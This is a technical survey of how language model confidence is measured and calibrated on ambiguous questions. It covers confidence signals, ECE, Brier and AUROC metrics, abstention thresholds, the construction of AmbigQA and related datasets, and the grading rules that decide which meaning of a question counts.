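# Calibration of language model confidence on ambiguous questions across datasets

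## Confidence, calibration and abstention in question answering

A language model's confidence is a number taken as the probability that its answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. In the usual example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibrated confidence helps people decide whether to rely on an answer, check it or discard it. Calibration is harder to test when a question has more than one reasonable meaning, because several different answers may be right. It is also less reliable when the questions differ from those developers used to tune the confidence.

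A common setting for such tests is closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compare this to a closed-book exam, and answering with the help of outside sources to an open-book one. The questions typically come from TriviaQA, a collection from quiz league websites, or from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. A grader compares each answer with a list of reference answers and records a 1 for correct or a 0 for wrong.

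Automatic graders also make mistakes, which affect any calibration figure based on their grades. Roberts et al. reread 150 answers from Google's T5 model that automatic grading had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. The rest were paraphrases, valid answers missing from the reference list, or replies to questions whose answers depend on their original context.

### Four confidence signals

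The most direct confidence signal is the likelihood of the answer's tokens. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the likelihood of the whole answer $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ to a question $q$:

$$p(\sigma \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{i-1}, q)$$

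The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out a deeper problem, which is that the likelihood applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. A model that splits its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and "President Washington" gives each a low likelihood, even if it would never name anyone else.

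The likelihood also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models on four datasets, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt. The ranking of answers by confidence also changed, so rescaling the scores would not remove the difference.

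Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids some of these problems. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the likeliest token at every step, with ten more answers sampled with some randomness. If seven of the ten match the greedy answer, the confidence is 0.7. They call this measure sampling repetition. They also test sampling diversity, which is one minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. Both measures require ten extra answers per question, and neither detects an error that the model repeats every time.

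P(True) is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the "True" option. Where the two options are the single tokens True and False, this amounts to

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

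with $\ell$ standing for the model's raw score for each token. Paraphrases no longer matter much, since the model assesses one proposed answer whatever its wording. In the 2022 experiments P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and typically sat near 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples, and on short-answer tasks also when the model could see several of its other sampled answers.

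Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its output, such as "61%". Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a prompt was often enough. When they asked gpt-3.5-turbo for a guess and a probability on TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07, compared with 0.14 when they used agreement among ten samples as the confidence measure. Stated confidence requires only a single response and no access to the model's internals, but the response must contain a readable number. The share of responses that contain one is called the confidence coverage.

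However, models' stated confidence scores tend to cluster. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small open models on a set of training problems. They found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence score below 0.5, and that the scores for wrong answers were also concentrated at the top of the scale.

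The four signals often disagree, which suggests that they do not measure one underlying thing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of them for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science test. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. Fifty questions are too few to settle the order, but the results show that which signal performs best can depend on the measure used.

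### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a test yields $n$ answers, with confidence $p_i$ for answer $i$ and a grade $y_i$ of 1 or 0. Perfect calibration means that among answers with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ is correct, for every $c$ between 0 and 1. No finite test can check every value, so evaluators sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, or bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighted by size:

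$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Guo et al. use bins of equal width, while Kadavath et al. and Cole et al. put the same number of answers in each bin. How answers are binned can change the ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen for the same scores.

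The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and grade:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. On four-option questions, random guessing with a stated confidence of 0.25 scores 0.1875 on average. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen commercial models for their confidence on 200 such questions, many of them chosen to be unanswerable or to invite overconfidence. The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five did worse than random guessing at 0.25 confidence.

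AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{correct}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{correct}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

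Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A small example shows how ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are calculated. Suppose a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9, of which seven are correct, and ten at 0.5, of which five are correct. Its overall accuracy is 60%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the seven correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the three wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 2.5. The ten answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, which adds another 2.5, so the score is 5/20, or 0.25. AUROC compares each of the twelve correct answers with each of the eight wrong ones, making 96 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs, the wrong one does in 15, and the two tie in 46. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (35 + 23)/96,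 or about 0.60.

Now keep the answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence of 0.9 to 0.7 fixes the calibration completely without changing the ranking. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6, the overall accuracy, also brings ECE to zero, but the confidence then no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even so, this constant confidence gets a better Brier score than the original values.

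The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. When answers are grouped by confidence, it equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, and resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy $a$ and equals $a(1-a)$. In the original example, the score is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. A constant confidence of 0.6 removes the reliability penalty of 0.02 but reduces resolution by only 0.01, so the score improves to 0.24.

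Choosing between real confidence signals by ECE alone can also favor the one that is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models, after recalibrating the stated values. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

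Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between models. If a model gives every answer confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$, its ECE is $|a-q|$. Two models that are always 100% confident therefore have ECEs of 0.10 and 0.40 if one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that controlling for accuracy often reverses the order of two models. Similarly, a lower ECE on an easier dataset may reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration.

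### Abstaining below a threshold

A system that has a confidence signal can use it to abstain. Under the threshold rule, it gives its answer if the confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ and declines otherwise. The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected score of

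$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such a threshold and its penalty into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. Plain accuracy scoring treats mistakes and abstentions alike, so a guess can only help.

Open models hardly follow a confidence threshold that is only stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Applying the threshold in a program outside the model at least guarantees that raising it never leads to more answers.

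Evaluators measure a system that can abstain by its answer coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Both are needed, since a system that always abstains makes no mistakes. Improving one usually worsens the other, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) improved both in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate component to decide which of the model Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA answers to release. Compared with a filter based on recalibrated P(True), it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

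In the twenty-answer example, a threshold of 0.8 releases the ten answers with a confidence of 0.9. Answer coverage is 50%, and accuracy on the released answers is 70%. With the matching penalty of four points per mistake, the system gains seven points and loses twelve, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The loss comes from overconfidence rather than poor ranking. Calibrated confidence for these answers would have been 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the system would have withheld them.

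C@80 is the largest share of questions, counted from the most confident answer down, for which accuracy is at least 80%. It does not require a confidence threshold to be chosen in advance. In the example, C@80 is zero because accuracy in the most confident group is only 70%. If eight answers in that group were correct instead of seven, C@80 would be 50%. C@80 depends on how the answers are ranked by confidence and how many are correct, so recalibration that preserves the ranking does not change it.

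Coverage at a fixed accuracy can also show larger differences between confidence signals than AUROC does. Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM model on the unambiguous part of Natural Questions, where it answered 52% correctly. Sampling repetition had an AUROC of 0.83 and a version of P(True) had 0.71. With accuracy on the answered questions held at 80%, the system could answer 45% of the questions using sampling repetition and only 9% using the version of P(True).

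### Uncertainty about the answer and about the question

All these measures treat wrong answers the same way, whatever the cause. Cole and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is not knowing the answer to a clear question, from denotational uncertainty, which is not knowing what the question means. One of their examples asks where the World Cup is going to be. Most people want the host country, but a fan who lives there may want the cities. A model could know both answers and still split its samples between them, so its sampling agreement would be low. It could also choose the same reading every time and report high confidence even when the user meant the other one.

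## How ambiguous question datasets are built

Testing confidence on ambiguous questions requires a set of questions already annotated with their possible meanings and the answer to each. A popular choice is the set that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) published with *AmbigQA*. One of its questions asks when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The ambiguity is easy to miss, but Wikipedia gives two dates, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the release in cinemas.

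AmbigNQ is the dataset for a task called AmbigQA, though later papers usually call both AmbigQA. In the task, a system must give every plausible answer to a question and pair each one with a disambiguated rewrite, a minimally edited version of the question for which only that answer is correct. For the question about the film, one rewrite adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas". AmbigNQ consists of 14,042 questions with their answers and rewrites. Researchers testing confidence tend to use the dataset but ask the model for only one answer to each question.

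Under this definition, a question is ambiguous only if its meanings lead to different answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "latent ambiguity" for questions whose meanings happen to share an answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. AmbigQA does not count these questions as ambiguous, but this makes little difference when the aim is to predict whether an answer is correct.

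### From search queries to annotated questions

The questions come from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions limited to searches with a short answer on Wikipedia. The people who typed them did not know the answer, so most of the ambiguity is accidental. In the NQ-Open test set, five people had annotated each question, and two annotators' answers matched only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguity.

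Workers were hired through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk in February and March 2020. In the first stage, called generation, a worker received a question and a search box for English Wikipedia. The worker looked for every plausible answer and, if there were several, rewrote the question to fit each one. Workers could skip a question if it was badly formed, too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" The most open-ended questions are therefore probably underrepresented.

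The second stage was validation. Two workers searched independently for answers to each development and test question. Their lists matched exactly for 37% of questions, which were not reviewed. For the rest, a third worker marked each list as correct or incorrect, or combined the valid answers into a new one. This validator could see the Wikipedia pages the first two had opened and could search for more. Training questions had one worker and no validation.

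| Split | Questions | More than one answer | Four or more answers | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 47% | 10% | One worker |
| Development | 2,002 | 51% | 13% | Two workers and a validator |
| Test | 2,004 | 56% | 16% | Two workers and a validator |

These shares depend on the counting rule. Where validators accepted two lists of different lengths, Min and colleagues counted the shorter one, which makes about 49% of all questions ambiguous. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), which builds a new dataset on AmbigQA, counts every question that at least one annotator found ambiguous, which gives 7,207 questions, or 51%.

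The higher share in the test set partly reflects how NQ-Open selected its questions. A question entered NQ-Open if at least one annotator found a short answer, and development questions had one annotator while test questions had five. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding an answer, the question has a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 97% chance of entering the test set. The test set therefore contains more difficult questions, which alone can make a model's accuracy differ between the two sets. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) notes that the public release leaves out the test answers. The 2,002 development questions are therefore the natural choice for evaluating confidence.

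About half the questions in AmbigQA have a single recorded answer, so being in the dataset does not make a question ambiguous. *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2024) describes 1,000 randomly chosen training questions as ambiguous, although by the paper's own count 879 of them (88%) had only one answer, far more than the 53% predicted by the published statistics. Its results are therefore weak evidence about ambiguity.

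### Types of ambiguity

Min and colleagues sorted 100 random development items by source of ambiguity. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have more than one source.

| Type | Share | Example and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event reference | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? Season 5 (informally) or season 7 (legally) |
| Property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
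| Entity reference | 23% | How many career sacks does the football player Clay Matthews have? 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| Answer type | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? Hillsong Live (the group) or Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Time dependence | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? 1 October 2017 (season 16) or 25 September 2016 (season 15) |
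| Several sub-questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? Winston Churchill (prime minister) and Victor Hope (viceroy) |

One possible taxonomy, from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), has six types of ambiguity, including scope (whether "where" means a continent or a single battlefield) and version (which of several films with the same character). AmbigQA does not label types, so researchers who want to compare calibration across them have to label the questions themselves. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that AmbigQA does not mark the words responsible for the ambiguity either.

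AmbigQA also does not record how likely each meaning is. The task definition treats all the answers as equally plausible, but a person asking who "did" a song is more likely to want the famous performer than a little-known songwriter. Min and colleagues examined 15 ambiguous questions for which their own model gave only one of the correct answers. In four cases this was arguably the most likely answer, while in the other eleven it was hard to prefer one answer over the rest. A model that confidently picks one meaning may therefore be choosing sensibly on some questions and arbitrarily on others, and AmbigQA's labels do not distinguish the two.

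### Reliability of the labels

To measure agreement, Min and colleagues used one worker's list of answers as the reference for another's. Precision is the share of the second worker's answers that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of reference answers that the second worker found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

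If one worker lists two answers and the other finds only one of them, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. On the development set, first-stage workers had an average F1 of 60.8%. Validators then made changes for 24% of the questions, usually because one worker had missed an answer or included an invalid one.

Two co-authors also annotated a sample of 50 validated questions, and their average F1 with the workers was 89.0. This suggests that people largely agree on whether a proposed answer is valid, although they often fail to find the same answers on their own. The list of answers may still be incomplete despite this agreement, because validators started from what others had found.

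Results from Stelmakh and colleagues also suggest that finding every answer is hard. They asked people to write a paragraph covering all the interpretations of a question, without showing them AmbigQA's list of answers. These paragraphs contained 51.8% of the listed answers on average, compared with 98.4% when the writers had the list. Some of the difference may be because the writers without the list had less training and worded answers differently, as the score required an exact match.

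The "unambiguous" label means only that nobody found a second answer. Missed answers are probably most common in the training set, where a single worker's search decided the label. Suppose that 55 of every 100 questions have a second answer and that a worker finds it 85% of the time. The worker would mark about 47 questions as ambiguous, as in the actual training set. Of the 53 marked unambiguous, about 8 would have a second answer that the worker missed. These rates are illustrative, since the true share of questions with a second answer is unknown.

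A model that gives one of these missing answers is graded wrong and looks overconfident. This also affects Cole and colleagues' results on unambiguous Natural Questions, because they used AmbigQA's labels to select those questions.

Some recorded answers are wrong or doubtful. ASQA's annotators raised concerns about 474 (7%) of the 6,790 ambiguous questions considered for that dataset, though some may have been misunderstandings. Min and colleagues found incorrect references for 2 of 50 development questions. For 29.4% of development questions, the new answers did not include the original NQ-Open answer. In a sample of 50 such questions, the new answers were correct in 92% of cases. The mismatch was most often due to different wording (44%), and in another 22% of cases the NQ-Open answer was wrong. The same model output can therefore receive different grades depending on which reference list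 the evaluator uses.

Annotators also had different thresholds for calling a question ambiguous. One AmbigQA question asks when the First World War broke out, which could refer to a political or a military event. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) decided against automatically converting AmbigQA's annotations into a yes-or-no ambiguity label because they considered the annotators' standards too inconsistent and the distinctions too dependent on detailed knowledge. They used only a small number of examples they had checked by hand.

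Ambiguity that appears only after research is also hard to detect from the question or from a model's uncertainty. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried predicted AmbigQA's label with 58% accuracy, when 53% of the questions were ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did better using the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which gave an AUROC of up to 0.73, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for ordinary uncertainty scores. Inconsistent labels would lower such figures even for a perfect detector, so the figures do not show how much of the failure is due to the models.

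### Questions that depend on time or place

Some questions would have an unmanageable number of answers if every possible date counted, so Min and colleagues told workers to cover at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. For the *Family Guy* question, the workers gave the release dates of seasons 14, 15 and 16. If a model gives the date of a later season, its answer does not match any of these, even if it is correct today.

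The cut-off applied only when workers noticed that a question depended on time. Another question asks how many times the cricket team CSK has reached the Indian Premier League final. The reference answer is eight, but CSK reached its eighth final in 2019. So AmbigQA mixes answers from before 2018 with answers from the Wikipedia of early 2020. Adding "as of January 2018" to every prompt would make some reference answers wrong.

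*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) argues that the 13% share of time-dependent questions in AmbigQA is too low, because a question can depend on time and also be ambiguous in another way, and because people tend not to call a question ambiguous if it has one answer here and now. It estimates that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where someone asks.

For the temporal part of SituatedQA, three workers judged whether the answer to a question changes over time, and at least two had to agree. Another worker then wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the start and end dates of each. A second worker checked the timelines in the development and test sets. Each timeline yielded several combinations of question, date and answer. For example, the player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen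 in 2014.

Questions that depend on place were rarer, because annotators of earlier datasets had often rejected them as too ambiguous. Zhang and Choi used a program to create more by removing place names from NQ-Open questions. For the development and test sets, workers then supplied answers for up to two other places. One resulting question is when states were last created, and the answer is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. The test sets contain 2,795 temporal and 505 geographical examples.

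An evaluator can isolate the effect of one missing piece of information by asking the question with and without the date or place and comparing the model's confidence. However, adding the context does not remove uncertainty about the facts. The retrieval-based system that Zhang and Choi tested, which looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, gave the current answer correctly 19.5% of the time and the previous answer only 6.2%.

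SituatedQA's reference answers are also not fully reliable. Zhang and Choi answered 100 temporal and 100 geographical questions themselves and matched the reference answers on only 57% and 34%, respectively. They attribute the mismatches to remaining ambiguity and different ways of writing the same answer. Low accuracy on the dataset therefore partly reflects the grading. The dataset is also a poor test of whether a model can detect ambiguity, because Cole and colleagues observe that its questions tend to follow templates that obviously leave out a detail.

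### Long answers that cover several meanings

ASQA replaces the list of short answers with a paragraph, 65 words long on average. If someone asks who ruled France in 1830, a good answer names both rulers and explains that a revolution replaced one with the other. Stelmakh and colleagues started with AmbigQA's 7,207 ambiguous questions and removed 417 that had more than six rewrites. They then removed the 474 questions that annotators had concerns about, leaving 6,316.

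ASQA can test whether a system recognizes and explains a question's different interpretations, which a single short answer cannot show. It is less suited to measuring calibration, because the usual measures need one grade per answer and a paragraph can be right about one interpretation but wrong about another. It also has no unambiguous questions for comparison. Cole and colleagues used ASQA mainly to filter AmbigQA, keeping only the examples that ASQA's annotators had also worked on.

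In AmbigQA and ASQA, several rewrites of one question can have the same answer. One question asks whom the "mother of dragons" in *A Song of Ice and Fire* was married to. Two rewrites ask separately about her first and second husbands, and two more identify the same men by their titles. Treating each rewrite as a separate test question counts both answers twice. This could considerably affect a large evaluation, as Su and Cardie obtained 2,460 rewrites from 575 ambiguous questions.

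### Newer sets for testing confidence

A clear question can also have several correct answers, such as one asking for an animal that lives in the desert. *MAQA* (2024) contains such questions and compares them with AmbigQA. For existing uncertainty measures, AUROC dropped much more from single-answer to multiple-answer questions on MAQA than on AmbigQA. This is probably because most ambiguous questions still call for one answer, so a model can settle on a single meaning and its samples may agree even when the dataset records several answers.

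*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing information about how likely each answer is. Its datasets, AmbigQA\* and MAQA\*, add a reference probability distribution over the answers to each question. Researchers can then separate variation that the question justifies from variation due to a lack of knowledge. This separation depends on the reference distribution, which may not match what a particular group of users means.

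Comparing AmbigQA's ambiguous questions with an ordinary benchmark would not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because ordinary benchmarks differ from AmbigQA in topic and difficulty and also contain ambiguous questions. Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for questions that lacked necessary context. It flagged 15.9% of a TriviaQA sample and 53.4% of FRAMES, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. These estimates are rough because the model was right on only 77% of the expert-checked examples.

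For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took MAQA questions derived from Natural Questions and used GPT-5 to rewrite them, creating three versions of each. The first version has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as either main faction in the English Civil War. The third removes key information from the first, so that nobody can answer it without clarification. People checked and corrected the rewrites, leaving 539 sets of three questions.

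The matched versions keep topic and source largely constant while changing the reason for the uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models by checking how much accuracy improved when they discarded the least certain answers. A score of 0 means a measure did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is ideal. Stated confidence had an average score of 0.61 on the clear questions, 0.42 when they added the ambiguous versions, and 0.26 on questions with several correct answers.

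The ambiguous versions differ from natural search queries, however, because editors removed information until the question had no answer. The grader accepted only a request for clarification as correct. The set can therefore show whether low confidence identifies questions that need clarification but, unlike AmbigQA, not whether a model's confidence matches its chance of giving a valid answer to a question that people asked without noticing the ambiguity.

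## What counts as a correct answer when a question has several meanings

An answer to an ambiguous question may be correct for one meaning and wrong for another, so an evaluator has to decide which meanings count before testing whether a model's confidence is calibrated. This choice can change the appropriate confidence for the same answer from 0.90 to 0.54.

### From meanings to answers

Cole and colleagues treat answering a question as two steps, which are working out what the question means and then finding the answer. With $d$ standing for a meaning, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is

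$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

This follows from the rules of probability. If every question has exactly one meaning each time it is asked, then $P(a \mid q)$ is the sum of $P(a, d \mid q)$ over all meanings $d$. Each term equals $P(a \mid d, q)\,P(d \mid q)$. Once the meaning is known, the original wording adds no information about the answer, so $P(a \mid d, q)$ equals $P(a \mid d)$.

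The formula can describe either the model or the person asking. For a model that samples its answers, $P(d \mid q)$ is how often it answers under each meaning, and $P(a \mid q)$ is how often it gives the answer. For someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, $P(d \mid q)$ is how likely the asker is to intend each meaning, and $P(a \mid d)$ is the chance that the answer is right for that meaning. The sum is the chance that the answer is right for the meaning the asker intended. This chance can differ from how often the model gives the answer, even if the model has all the facts right, because it may answer under each meaning more or less often than askers intend that meaning.

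### Three grading rules

The most common rule is the any-meaning rule, under which an answer is correct if it matches the reference answer for any annotated meaning. For example, Staliūnaitė and colleagues score an answer against each reference separately and keep the highest score.

Under the stated-meaning rule, the response must specify which meaning it answers and be correct for that meaning. Under the intended-meaning rule, it must be correct for the meaning the asker had in mind.

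One question in AmbigQA is how many career sacks Clay Matthews has. Suppose 60% of the people who ask it mean Clay Matthews III and 40% mean Clay Matthews Jr., and a model answers "91.5". Given the model's information, this answer has a 90% chance of being right for Clay Matthews III and no chance of being right for Clay Matthews Jr.

| Grading rule | Calculation | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
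| Any meaning | 0.90 + 0 | 0.90 |
| Stated meaning, if the model names Clay Matthews III | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stated meaning, if the model names Clay Matthews Jr. | 0 | 0 |
| Intended meaning | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.54 |

(Adding the probabilities under the any-meaning rule works here because the two players have different totals, so one number cannot be right for both.)

A model that has a confidence of 0.90 on many questions like this one has an ECE of zero under the any-meaning rule and 0.36 under the intended-meaning rule. The rule also affects whether the model should abstain. With a threshold of 0.8 and the matching penalty of four points per mistake, answering earns 0.5 points on average under the any-meaning rule and loses 1.3 points under the intended-meaning rule.

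Improving a model's factual accuracy closes only part of this gap. A model that always got both totals right should have a confidence of 1 under the any-meaning rule, but no more than 0.6 under the intended-meaning rule if it could give only one number. When every meaning has a different answer, confidence in a single answer under the intended-meaning rule should be no higher than the probability of the most likely meaning.

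The any-meaning rule also doesn't reward a model for answering the more likely meaning. If the model had given the other player's total and assigned the same probability to that total being right, its calibrated confidence would still be 0.90 under the any-meaning rule but would fall to 0.36 under the intended-meaning rule.

The stated-meaning rule at least checks that the answer fits the meaning the model states, and it lets users see if the model answered a meaning they didn't intend. To apply it, Cole and colleagues gave the model six worked examples, three of which included an interpretation before the answer. They found the annotated rewrite of the question that shared the most words with the model's interpretation and accepted only the answer to that rewrite. This "strict" grading lowered accuracy on AmbigQA by about three percentage points compared with the any-meaning rule.

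Matching interpretations by shared words is error-prone because rewrites of the same question share most of their words. When Min and colleagues scored rewrites by their overlap with the reference, an unchanged copy of the original question scored 47.4, higher than their rewriting model's 40.1. They therefore added a measure that compares only the words added to or deleted from the original. A similar measure would probably make strict grading more reliable.

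### Why AmbigQA cannot score the intended meaning

AmbigQA supplies the reference answers needed for the any-meaning and stated-meaning rules. It does not supply the probabilities $P(d \mid q)$ needed for the intended-meaning rule, because nobody recorded what the people who typed the searches meant.

Giving every listed meaning the same weight is a poor substitute. In the example, equal weights would give a confidence of 0.45 instead of 0.54. The error would be much larger for a question with one obvious meaning and three obscure ones, because a perfect answer to the obvious meaning would get a confidence of only 0.25.

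A language model can also estimate the weights. Nahum and colleagues show a model the question with a list of possible interpretations and ask for the relative likelihood of each. Their example is a question about whose face is on the ten-dollar bill, which more likely refers to the US bill than to the Canadian or Australian one. Using these estimates instead of simple counts helped two of three models detect ambiguous AmbigQA questions, raising AUROC from 0.64 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.60 to 0.63 for Llama-3.2-90B. It made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are weak evidence about the weights, since a model can detect that a question is ambiguous without knowing what most people mean by it.

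Tomov and colleagues added reference probabilities to AmbigQA based on how often facts occur together in text. For a question asking for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. These counts may show which answer a model trained on a lot of text should produce more often, but they don't measure what askers want. In this case, anyone asking for one princess would presumably accept either name.

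### When knowing two answers looks like doubt

Suppose a model knows the totals for both Clay Matthews III and Clay Matthews Jr., and gives the total for Matthews III in six of ten samples and the total for Matthews Jr. in the other four. If its greedy answer is the total for Matthews III, sampling repetition gives a confidence of 0.6. Under the any-meaning rule, that answer is certain to be correct, so the model looks underconfident by 0.4. Under the intended-meaning rule, the same confidence is perfectly calibrated if 60% of askers mean Matthews III and 40% mean Matthews Jr.

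A model that knows both totals but always answers for Clay Matthews III has the opposite problem:

| Behavior of the model | Confidence | Accuracy, any meaning | Accuracy, intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its samples 6 to 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Always gives the total for Clay Matthews III | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The any-meaning rule therefore favors the model that ignores the ambiguity, and the intended-meaning rule favors the one whose uncertainty reflects it.

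*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the underconfidence with two questions about headache medicine. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so its confidence in that answer is 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it answers acetaminophen in six samples and ibuprofen in twelve. Again, 18 of 20 samples are correct, but its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

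To measure the effect, they built a set of 12,000 factual questions called MACE, with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions use the same templates whatever the number of answers. For example, a question may ask for one person who received an award between two dates, and a wider range of dates allows more answers. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent:

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
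|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 92.3 |

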